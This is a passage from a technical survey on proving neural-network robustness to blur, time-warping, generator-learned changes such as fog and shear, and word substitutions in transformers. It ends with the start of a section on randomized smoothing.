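This convenience comes from a narrow specification. VeriS proves robustness only to one fixed filter at varying strength, so each new blur length or direction needs its own proof. At z = 0.5, for example, the picture is a blend of the sharp version and the fully blurred one. A camera that moved half as far would produce a different picture, which the proof does not cover.

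VeriS also handles time-warping, which shifts each moment of a recording slightly earlier or later. The formula mixes neighbouring values much as rotation does, giving a value at distance k the weight max(0, 1 − |k|). Verifiers handled the absolute value poorly and solved none of the 1,944 time-warping problems. Replacing |k| with the equivalent ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k) allowed them to solve 947. The layers added in front of the network compare each of the 4,000 positions in a speech recording with every other. This means computing 16 million weights with three ReLUs each, which takes 48 million neurons, while the network itself has about 50,000 parameters.

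The whole evaluation had 5,508 problems, and its headline figure is that VeriS "successfully verifies 78%". That figure includes 760 problems for which the verifier found a counterexample. It proved robustness in 3,529, or 64%. The share varied a great deal:

| Change and task | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on speech commands | 1,080 | 1,005 | 46 | 29 |
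| Filters on heart recordings | 864 | 478 | 258 | 128 |
| Motion blur on pictures | 1,620 | 1,099 | 456 | 65 |
| Time-warping on speech commands | 1,080 | 380 | 0 | 700 |
| Time-warping on heart recordings | 864 | 567 | 0 | 297 |

The networks had between 36,000 and 2.5 million parameters, and the time limit was 30 seconds for filters and 60 for time-warping. In a comparison from the VeriS paper, a separate range for each input value replaced the filters. The verifier proved none of the 3,564 filter problems this way, even at the lowest strength. It reported counterexamples for nearly all of them, but the filter could never produce those inputs.

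### What limits these methods

The computing a proof needs is roughly the number of slices times the computing for one pass. The number of slices grows exponentially with the number of settings that vary together. If one setting takes 20 slices, two at the same fineness take 400 and four take 160,000. In the VeeP experiments, verifying a small CIFAR-10 network took about 8 minutes on one graphics processor for brightness alone. Brightness and contrast together took 73 minutes on eight processors, about 74 times as much computing, even though the target range was smaller. Yang and colleagues could verify four changes at once on CIFAR-10, but only for rotations of up to 1 degree and changes of up to 1% in scale and contrast.

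The verifier's success also depends heavily on what it splits. In the VeriS experiments on low-pass filters, which remove high-pitched sound, α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the problems when it split the range of z and 39% when it split neurons. General-purpose settings can therefore make these problems look much harder than they are.

For larger ImageNet models, researchers have mostly used methods with weaker guarantees. Many use randomized smoothing, and *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) applies a black-box search called GeoRobust to vision transformers.

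Deterministic proofs also become harder as networks get deeper. Mohapatra and colleagues tested digit-recognition networks with two, three and four layers of 1,024 neurons. A grid search found the first failures at similar rotations, averaging 51, 50 and 49 degrees, but the rotation that a single pass could certify without splitting fell from 0.63 to 0.49 to 0.26 degrees. The deeper networks were almost as robust, as far as the search could tell, but each pass covered less of the range and had more layers to process.

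## Proofs for changes learned from data

No simple formula can add snow to a photograph of a clear road, because the result depends on what is in the scene and how far away it is. The same is true of fog, changing daylight and wear on a painted sign. Researchers can collect pictures with and without the change and train a generative model to reproduce it. Because the model is a neural network, a verifier can analyse it together with the classifier. The proof covers only the pictures that the model can produce, so its value depends on how well they match the real change.

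### A generator in place of a formula

Let G(x, z) be a generator that takes a picture x and a latent code z, and outputs a changed version of x. One code might add light fog and another thick fog. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, define the *learned perturbation set* as every picture that the generator produces from x while the code stays within a radius ε:

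S(x) = {G(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

This is a ball of codes instead of pictures. A code may contain only eight numbers, and changing one of them alters many pixels together, as a real change in the weather would.

As with rotation, the verifier treats the change and the classifier f as one network, f(G(x, z)), and tries to prove that its margin is positive for every code z in the ball. Here, however, the layers before the classifier are learned, so they may represent the change inaccurately.

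### When a learned set matches the real change

Wong and Kolter train on pairs, each made up of an original picture and a changed version of it. Their generator is part of a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which consists of three networks:

- The encoder takes both pictures and outputs a normal distribution of codes that could describe the change.
- The prior network takes only the original and outputs the distribution of codes to expect, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).
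- The decoder is the generator G.

Training reduces both the decoder's error in reproducing the changed picture and the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's. The radius ε is measured in standard deviations from the mean μ(x).

When both quantities are small, the learned set must contain a close match to the real changed picture. Suppose that, for one pair, the decoder's expected squared error is at most E and the divergence is at most K/2. Let r be the radius that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Wong and Kolter proved that some code within the radius

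ε = B × r + √K

produces a picture whose squared distance from the real one is at most E/(1 − α). B is a constant that depends on the divergence and approaches 1 as the divergence approaches zero. With α = 0.5, for example, the error is at most 2E, and r is about 2.7 for a code of eight numbers.

The theorem is not useful for a picture with a large E or K, so it needs support from measurements on pictures outside the training set. Wong and Kolter trained one generator on CIFAR-10 pictures with twelve kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and blur. On test pictures, the closest match they could find in the learned set had an average squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for a random member of the set. For a collection of a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions, the figures were 0.006 and 0.049.

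The theorem also doesn't restrict what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. As the spike gets taller and narrower, the function's average approaches zero while its peak grows without limit. Similarly, a generator can have a tiny average error and still produce a meaningless picture at some code inside the ball.

### Sigmoid outputs and refinement

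Wong and Kolter's certificates for these sets are probabilistic. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) aimed to give deterministic proofs for the same kind of generator. The main obstacle was the last layer, where image generators usually apply an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), to turn any number v into a pixel value between 0 and 1. An MNIST generator has 784 sigmoids, one per pixel, and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072.

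Splitting a ReLU at zero removes the relaxation error, but a sigmoid stays curved however finely a verifier splits it. The verifiers available to Wu and colleagues bounded each sigmoid with one pair of lines and could not tighten those bounds if the proof failed.

Suppose the input to a sigmoid lies between 0 and 4. The output rises from 0.5 to 0.982 along a curve that bends downwards, so the straight line joining its ends is a valid lower bound. At an input of 1, this line is at 0.62, while the true output is 0.731. The verifier might therefore report a counterexample in which the input is 1 and the output is 0.65. This counterexample is *spurious*, because the real network never produces that pair of values.

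Wu and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to decide where to tighten the bounds. They replace the single line with two segments that meet on the curve at (1, 0.731), one starting at (0, 0.5) and the other ending at (4, 0.982). Both stay below the curve, so the bound is still sound, and it now excludes the output of 0.65. The verifier retries the proof with the new bound and repeats the process until it succeeds, finds a genuine counterexample or runs out of time. This method is called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*.

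Each new bound has a corner, which gives the verifier another case to split. The program therefore adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. Wu and colleagues also tried giving every sigmoid extra segments from the start, but this worked less well. On sheared digits with their smallest networks, the average certified radius was 0.104 with a single pass, 0.139 with branch and bound but fixed sigmoid lines, 0.137 with two segments everywhere, and 0.157 with guided refinement, about 13% more than with ordinary branch and bound.

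More recent verifiers handle curved functions in other ways. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that α,β-CROWN now applies branch and bound to general nonlinear functions as well as ReLUs. The competition also included a problem set called Dist Shift, whose networks have 792 inputs and 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. These figures fit the query of Wu and colleagues, whose digit networks take 784 pixels and 8 latent numbers as input and have about 343,000 parameters in the smallest combination.

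### How many images the proofs covered

For their main test, Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each kind of change. They took the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly and allowed 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many images were certified at each of three radii.

| Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
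| MNIST contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The published counts do not separate images with a real failure from those on which the verifier timed out. The classifiers were also very small. The MNIST classifier had about 109,000 parameters, and the layer sizes of the CIFAR-10 classifier imply about 4,000.

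The radii are hard to interpret. They measure standard deviations in the code, and each generator has its own code, so a radius of 0.1 for shear is not comparable to 0.1 for brightness. By contrast, a proof that uses the formula for rotation gives its range in degrees. Each set is also centred on the code μ(x), which represents a typical changed picture rather than the original, so a proof at radius 0.1 for fog covers pictures close to one typical foggy version of the scene.

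All of these radii are small compared with the variation the generators model. Eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution all fall within 0.5 of zero only about once in 2,000 draws. If real changes are spread roughly as the prior network predicts, even the largest sets in the table leave out nearly all of them. Wong and Kolter's theorem does not help here, because at this radius 1 − α is below 0.001 and the permitted error is more than a thousand times E. Wong and Kolter themselves chose a radius large enough to contain the average code of every held-out pair, which avoids leaving out real changes but makes proofs much harder.

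Training helped considerably. Wu and colleagues compared four methods on sheared digits, using the first 500 correctly classified images for each. They checked "targeted" robustness, which usually means robustness against one chosen wrong class.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on generated shears | Certified at radius 0.05 | Certified at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
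| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Against pixel noise | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Against generated shears | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

The method in the last row searches for the codes that produce the hardest pictures for the classifier and trains on those pictures. It raised the certified share at radius 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Because training and testing both used generated shears, the gain on real shears could be smaller.

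Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that stay useful across different training conditions, gave almost the same accuracy on generated shears as training against pixel noise. However, the share of inputs certified at radius 0.1 was only half as high. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The result is consistent with that, but the network trained with invariant risk minimization may just have been harder to verify than the other.

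### Keeping an aircraft on a runway

A generator can also replace the camera in a moving system. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network used to steer a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan as it taxis at 5 metres per second. The network takes an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. The steering angle is then −0.74p − 0.44θ.

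The generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers, and outputs a picture the camera might produce. The latent numbers capture differences between pictures taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the steering network gives a network with four inputs, compared with 128 for the steering network alone.

Katz and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles possible across all states in the cell and all latent codes. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next. Repeating this step showed which cells the aircraft might eventually reach, and which cells it might leave the runway from.

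The proof guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across the runway's width if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for some states in which the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, where there is probably too little time to turn. For starting positions anywhere on the runway and heading errors below 10 degrees, the set of states the aircraft could be in shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stayed there.

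To make this possible, Katz and colleagues simplified the pictures and the generator. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original camera pictures were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, while the steering network received 8 × 16 pixels in grey. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator with 2.76 million parameters, then trained a smaller network, with four layers of 256 neurons and 232,000 parameters, to imitate it.

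All 10,000 training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, so the guarantee does not cover those conditions.

### What a learned set leaves out, and what it should not contain

The main objection to these proofs is that they cover only images the generator can produce, which may not match real-world changes. The learned set may omit real changes or include images that no person would accept as showing the same thing, and these two errors have very different consequences.

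If the set leaves out real changes, a proof can succeed even though the classifier fails in real fog, and the verifier's output will not show the problem. For example, Katz and colleagues found that one of their small generators produced only pictures taken between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have covered no picture with a dash in view. They detected this by using the verifier to find, for each training picture, the closest picture that the generator could produce for the same state. The generator they chose came much closer to the training pictures, but this check can only detect omissions of things that appear in those pictures.

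If the set includes unacceptable pictures, the proof is harder than it needs to be and may fail because of a picture that does not matter. Katz and colleagues found that codes near the edge of the latent range often produced pictures with visible faults, so they cut the range of each latent number from ±1 to ±0.8. This barely changed their measure of coverage, but people still have to judge which codes to include.

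Wu and colleagues reply to the objection by pointing out that when a proof fails, the verifier produces a counterexample, a picture that a person can inspect. If the picture is a plausible snowy stop sign, the fault is in the classifier, whereas a meaningless smear means the generator is faulty and may need more training data. Wu and colleagues compare this with industrial practice, where verification teams and product teams keep revising specifications together.

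Inspecting counterexamples is a good way to catch unacceptable images produced by a learned model of changes, but it doesn't address changes that the model omits. When a proof succeeds, there is no counterexample to inspect, so an omission can go unnoticed.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied how often a person would reject a counterexample from a pixel-distance ball. In one example, α,β-CROWN altered a handwritten 0 until the classifier labelled it 6, but the altered digit did look like a 6. They count such cases as false positives because an expert would accept the classifier's answer.

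Because an expert could not check thousands of pictures, Afzal and colleagues used a group of other classifiers instead and checked part of the results by hand. They found that 79 of 695 counterexamples (11%) for one MNIST network and 35 of 615 (6%) for one CIFAR-10 network were false positives. They then restricted the verifier to labels that the group had not accepted for the original picture. On the MNIST network, false positives fell to 22 of 682, and the number of proofs rose slightly, from 294 to 307.

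Most counterexamples were therefore genuine errors, at least for small pixel changes. The share of genuine errors could be quite different for learned sets, since a generator can bend or remove a whole stroke, which changes what digit the image shows more easily than faint noise does.

### Larger generators

The generators in these proofs are tiny by the standards of image generation. The newest results are from *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which studies a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The generator produces a 32 × 32 image for each distance, and the specification covers nearly 12 seconds of driving with 20 braking decisions per second. The table shows how many of 10,000 combinations of starting distance and speed each method settled. The earlier method is from *Scalable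 Surrogate Verification*.

| Generator | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe case found | Unsettled | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pictures, 430,000 parameters | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey pictures, 430,000 parameters | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour pictures, 29,000 parameters | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

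The original colour generator had 3.86 million parameters, and verification with it needed more memory than an H100 data-centre graphics processor has. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a network less than a hundredth of the size. Despite its size, the new generator reproduced unseen pictures better, scoring 0.82 for structural similarity compared with 0.49 for the original (identical pictures score 1).

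Their design also makes the perturbation set easier to interpret. Each latent number represents a physical quantity, such as a lighting condition, whose true value the simulator supplies during training. The distance and speed determine the shapes in the picture, while the latent numbers only rescale and shift its features. A range of latent numbers therefore corresponds to a stated range of physical conditions, unlike a radius in an ordinary latent code.

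The controller also restricted what could be proved. The colour results use a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters to estimate the distance to the obstacle. In a separate test limited to about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe for this network but only 10 for the original network, which used attention and had 1.73 million parameters. The original network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested on simulated pictures and that they have no formal guarantee relating their generator to a real camera.

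Verification researchers have begun to set problems with larger generators. Brix and colleagues list a competition benchmark whose networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, some with attention. Each network joins a generator of road pictures to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle, and the task is to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance requested of the generator. The benchmark tests whether verifiers can bound a large generator at all, and it covers only small ranges of the generator's five inputs.

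Diffusion models, which produce much of today's realistic synthetic imagery, would be even harder to verify with. Each generator in the proofs above produces an image in a single pass, while a diffusion model typically starts from noise and runs a large network many times to remove it. A verifier would have to bound the output of every pass before bounding the classifier's, and loose bounds from one pass would carry into the next.

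## Proofs for changes of wording in text

Text consists of separate symbols, so it cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts the way the brightness of a photograph can. There is also no natural distance that measures how much a rewording alters the meaning. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase may replace nearly every word and preserve it. Researchers therefore have to specify which rewordings to allow before they can prove that a classifier's answer stays the same under them.

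Researchers usually define the allowed changes by listing substitutes for each word. The perturbation set then contains every sentence that can be made by independently keeping or replacing each word. This set is finite, like the set of whole-pixel shifts of an image, but it is usually far too large to test exhaustively. In a 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word, each position has nine options, which gives 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ sentences. A computer testing a million sentences per second would need about 385,000 years. Longer texts have far more possible rewordings. The film reviews used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) had a median of 10³¹.

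Exhaustive testing is practical when only a few symbols may change, and it shows how many failures an attack can miss. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed up to three typing errors in short extracts from film reviews, which gave at most 1.4 million versions of each extract. One classifier they trained to resist the HotFlip attack was 74.9% accurate under that attack, but classified every version correctly for only 25.8% of the extracts.

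Jia and colleagues chose up to eight substitutes for each word from its close neighbours in a collection of word representations designed to keep opposites apart, and used a language model to reject substitutes that made the text much less natural. They also considered the shortcut of treating neighbouring words as the same word, so that no substitution could affect the answer. But chains of neighbours would then have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

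### Boxes around word embeddings

A language network first converts each word to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. Jia and colleagues take the embeddings of a word and all its substitutes and find the lowest and highest value of each number. These ranges form a box that contains every allowed choice at that position. A 20-word sentence needs only 20 boxes, and the method can use interval bounds to pass them all through the network together, however many sentences the substitutions can produce.

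The boxes also contain points that don't represent any word, and these can make a proof fail. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, with "great" at (0.9, 0.5), "good" at (0.6, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.4, 0.3), and the margin for a positive review is the first number minus the second. The three words have margins of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so all of them give a positive answer. The box around them spans 0.4 to 0.9 in the first number and 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. Its worst corner, (0.4, 0.5), has a margin of −0.1, so the proof fails even though no word is at that point.

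To reduce this problem, Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that transforms each embedding before the program draws the box. In the example, a layer that subtracted the second number from the first would turn the three words into 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the lowest value in the box would be the exact minimum. Without this layer, they could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

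They also trained the networks to have good interval bounds, much as Yang and colleagues later did for rotation. The table shows the results for a convolutional network on 1,000 reviews from IMDB, a film website. The attack searches for harmful combinations of substitutes.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly reworded reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
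| On interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the last network, less than 1% of the reviews remained unsettled, a much smaller gap than most of those for rotation. In exchange, ordinary accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%.

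A box for every word allows all the words to change at once, even if the specification permits only three changes. Huang and colleagues therefore start from a smaller shape. Let x be the embedded sentence and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the changes that three substitutions make to it. The sentence with all three substitutions is x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃, which is the average of x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃. A shape with corners at x and at x + 3d, for the change d made by each allowed substitution, therefore contains every sentence with up to three substitutions. The program runs each corner through the first layer, records the range of each neuron, and uses interval bounds for the later layers.

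Huang and colleagues trained networks on these bounds and then checked the networks exhaustively. With up to three typing errors, these networks classified 73.1% of the film extracts correctly in every version, compared with 10.3% after ordinary training. Synonyms did less damage, so training on the bounds helped less. With up to three synonyms, the figure was 76.5%, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training.

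All these networks were shallow, and the method does not extend to deep ones. Many text classifiers are built on BERT, a deep transformer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable certificate for BERT, because the intervals grew exponentially with depth.

### What attention adds

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, combine information from different words through a step called *attention*. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers by ordinary weighted sums, known as the query, the key and the value. It then does the following for each word i:

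1. It multiplies the query of word i by the key of each word j, number by number, and adds the products to get a score sⱼ.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the *softmax* function: wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).
3. It outputs the average of all the words' values, weighted by w₁ to wₙ.

In the networks of earlier sections, each layer multiplied its inputs by fixed weights. Attention multiplies two quantities that both change when the wording changes, so a verifier needs bounds for a product of two variables. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first verifier for transformers and found a simple formula. If x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

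xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, so it can serve as a lower bound in the same way as the straight line below a ReLU. A similar formula gives an upper bound.

This flat bound touches the curved surface xy along two edges of the allowed range and can be far below it elsewhere. A second valid bound, xy ≥ Bx + Ay − AB, uses the highest values of x and y, A and B, and touches the other two edges. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two, weighting the second bound by α and the first by 1 − α. Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 2, and the margin is xy − x − y + 2.5. Its true minimum is 0.5. The first bound is xy ≥ 0, which gives a margin of at least −1.5. The second is xy ≥ 2x + 2y − 4, which also gives −1.5. Mixing them equally gives xy ≥ x + y − 2, which cancels the x and y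 terms in the margin and leaves the exact minimum of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues show that choosing α is the same problem as choosing the slope of the line that bounds a ReLU from below, so a verifier can tune α by the same step-by-step method. The bound of Shi and colleagues corresponds to α = 0 everywhere.

Softmax loosens the bounds further. Suppose a sentence has two words whose scores are always equal and lie between 0 and 1. Each weight is then always 0.5. A verifier that treats the scores as independent must allow for one being 0 while the other is 1, which gives a range of 0.27 to 0.73 for each weight. Shi and colleagues bound the exponential, the division and the multiplication separately, so errors from one step carry into the next. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds softmax as a single function of all the scores. In the main comparison, this gave certified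 radii up to 2.9 times as large in about the same time.

### Certified radii in deeper transformers

Shi and colleagues used a ball in embedding space as the perturbation set, instead of a list of substitutes. One word's embedding may move up to distance ε in any direction while the other words stay fixed. The *certified radius* is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. They tested transformers that represent each word with 256 numbers, trained to classify Yelp business reviews as positive or negative. The table gives averages over ten reviews, using straight-line distance. For the last column, they tried every word in the vocabulary and found the nearest one that changed the model's classification.

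| Layers | Interval bounds | Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The deeper networks were about as hard to fool with real words as the shallower ones, but the certified radius fell by 85% from one layer to three. Looser bounds probably explain much of the fall, though the last column is not enough to confirm this. A network could also fail at a closer point that is not a word, and no sound verifier could certify a ball containing that point.

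Shi and colleagues considered BERT too hard to verify tightly. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) then introduced DeepT, which uses *zonotopes* to describe sets of values. In a zonotope, each value is a centre plus multiples of shared variables, so two values that depend on the same variable stay linked. Bonaert and colleagues reported average radii 28 times as large as before.

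Zhang and colleagues later ran DeepT on Yelp transformers with 128 numbers per word, and also combined their own softmax bounds with zonotopes. They tested the zonotope methods in a separate experiment, so comparisons between the left and right halves of this table are approximate.

| Layers | Shi and colleagues | GaLileo | DeepT | GaLileo with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 0.194 | 0.216 |
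| 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| 12 | not reported | not reported | 0.025 | 0.068 |

The advantage of zonotopes depends heavily on depth. DeepT certified a radius 1.4 times that of Shi and colleagues' method with three layers and about 16 times with six. Zonotopes also took longer, and DeepT averaged 112 seconds at 12 layers.

The largest network that Zhang and colleagues verified had 12 layers and represented each word with 512 numbers. Its layer sizes imply about 14 million parameters, excluding the word embeddings. On short film-review extracts, its average certified radius was 0.011, compared with 0.233 for a three-layer network of the same width. The radius also shrinks when more words are allowed to change. For a narrower three-layer network on the same data, it fell from 0.149 with the two most sensitive words allowed to change to 0.047 with five.

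Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 verification problems, each changing one word, on ten models with up to six layers, including TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT. Their tuned bounds certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those of Shi and colleagues on six-layer networks, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. These gains are smaller than the loss from adding layers. In the table above, the radius certified by the older method fell by a factor of 24 between three layers and six.

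*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result for a four-layer transformer with only 32 numbers in its internal representation. Applying bounds layer by layer at a radius of 0.005 certified one type of query in 12.5% of cases at the third layer and in none at the fourth. Approximating all the earlier layers with a single linear function restored the certificates. However, the paper estimates the approximation error from 30 nearby points, which does not guarantee a limit on the error over the whole set.

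The verified transformers also differ from standard ones because Shi, Zhang, Liu and their colleagues all removed a division from the normalization step that follows attention. Shi and colleagues found that this tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same, but a proof about the modified network does not apply to one that keeps the division.

### What a ball of embeddings means in words

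A proof with a certified radius of 0.05 covers no actual change of wording if the nearest other word is 0.3 away. Proofs for lists of substitutes avoid this problem because the region is built to contain every sentence the substitutes can form. Bonaert and colleagues also used DeepT to produce such proofs, certifying transformers on long sequences in which a synonym could replace any word. They estimated that testing every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

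Substitution lists leave out most paraphrases, which change the order or number of words. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, tried to cover whole-sentence changes. One of their examples is a chatbot that must recognize when a user is asking whether it is human, however the question is worded, because proposed laws would require it to disclose that it is not. They convert each sentence to one embedding and verify the network that classifies the embedding, but not the one that produces it.

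This makes verification much easier, but creates what Casadio and colleagues call the *embedding gap*, a mismatch between regions of embedding space and the meanings they are meant to represent. Almost no point in a region corresponds to a sentence, and there is no way to convert a point back into words to see what it means. They distinguish two ways a successful proof can then be misleading.

The region may contain very few real sentences. Casadio and colleagues found that smaller balls are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences with the same meaning. To find better regions, they generated variations of each sentence by changing letters, words or the whole sentence, enclosed the resulting embeddings in a box, and rotated the box to fit more closely. For example, if the embeddings lie within 0.05 of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), rotating the box reduces its area from about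 1 to about 0.14.

These boxes were easier to verify than balls and more likely to contain unseen sentences of the right kind. Part of the improvement came from choosing a better size, and part from the more precise shape. Training on the hardest points inside the boxes raised the proportion that could be verified, and by more than training on balls or adding reworded sentences to the data did.

The region may also contain sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase a message whose writer likes chatting to humans and asks "are you one?" It produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence falls inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong, just as a proof covering a 6 turned upside down guarantees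 an error. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting how often this happens alongside the share of regions verified. They also have people check generated sentences, which can catch changes of meaning in those sentences but not in the rest of the region.

Verifying classifiers of this kind has become a standard test problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a text benchmark, safeNLP, among the problems that general-purpose verifiers attempted.

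### Models that generate text

Large language models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the largest transformer in the proofs above. They also raise a new specification problem, because they produce text instead of choosing from a few classes. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and reads each token back before choosing the next. Rewording the prompt may change the first token of an answer, and every token after it, without making the answer wrong. We can use a margin to prove that the next token stays the same, but users often need only the meaning of the answer to stay the same, and no formula defines when two answers mean the same thing.

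Most large language models use a *decoder-only* design, in which each position draws only on the text before it. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verifier for this design. Unlike verifiers limited to word substitution, ARC-Tran also handles changes that lengthen or shorten a sentence and so shift the position of every later word. As the title indicates, the result concerns one-layer transformers.

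*BEAVER* (2025) verifies a different property of language models. It computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's output for one fixed prompt follows a given rule. The bounds start at 0 and 1, and the program tightens them by repeatedly extending partial answers. When it completes an answer that follows the rule, it adds that answer's probability to the lower bound. When the answer breaks the rule, it subtracts the probability from the upper bound. If completed answers with a total probability of 0.55 follow the rule and others with a total of 0.05 break it, the true probability is between 0.55 and 0.95.

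These bounds are deterministic and hold no matter when the program stops. They do not require bounds on the values inside the network, because the program only runs the model on specific text and reads the next-token probabilities. However, *BEAVER*'s guarantee covers many possible answers to one prompt, and robustness to rewording requires a guarantee across many prompts. One could run it on each of 100 rewordings, but not on the 1.2 × 10¹⁹ versions of a 20-word prompt. For sets of that size, methods for large language models rely on random sampling, so their certificates are probabilistic.

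## Probabilistic certificates from random transformations

Randomized smoothing produces certificates without analysing a network's internals, so the certificate calculation does not use the number of layers or parameters. The method runs the network on many randomly changed copies of an input and takes the most common label as the answer. If that label has a large enough majority, a theorem guarantees that it will remain the most common when the input itself changes by a limited amount.

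### From a vote to a radius

Suppose the change is a shift in brightness, which adds the same number e to every pixel. The program then takes four steps:

1. It draws values of e from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and runs the network on a copy of the picture shifted by each value.
2. It uses a small first batch of copies to guess which label, A, will win.
3. It counts how often A appears in a larger second batch. From this count it computes pA, a lower limit on the true probability of A, and pB, an upper limit on the probability of any other label. In practice pB is usually 1 − pA.
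4. It converts these limits into a radius:

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × 2.56 = 0.128. On a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), no brightness shift smaller than 0.128 can change the winning label.

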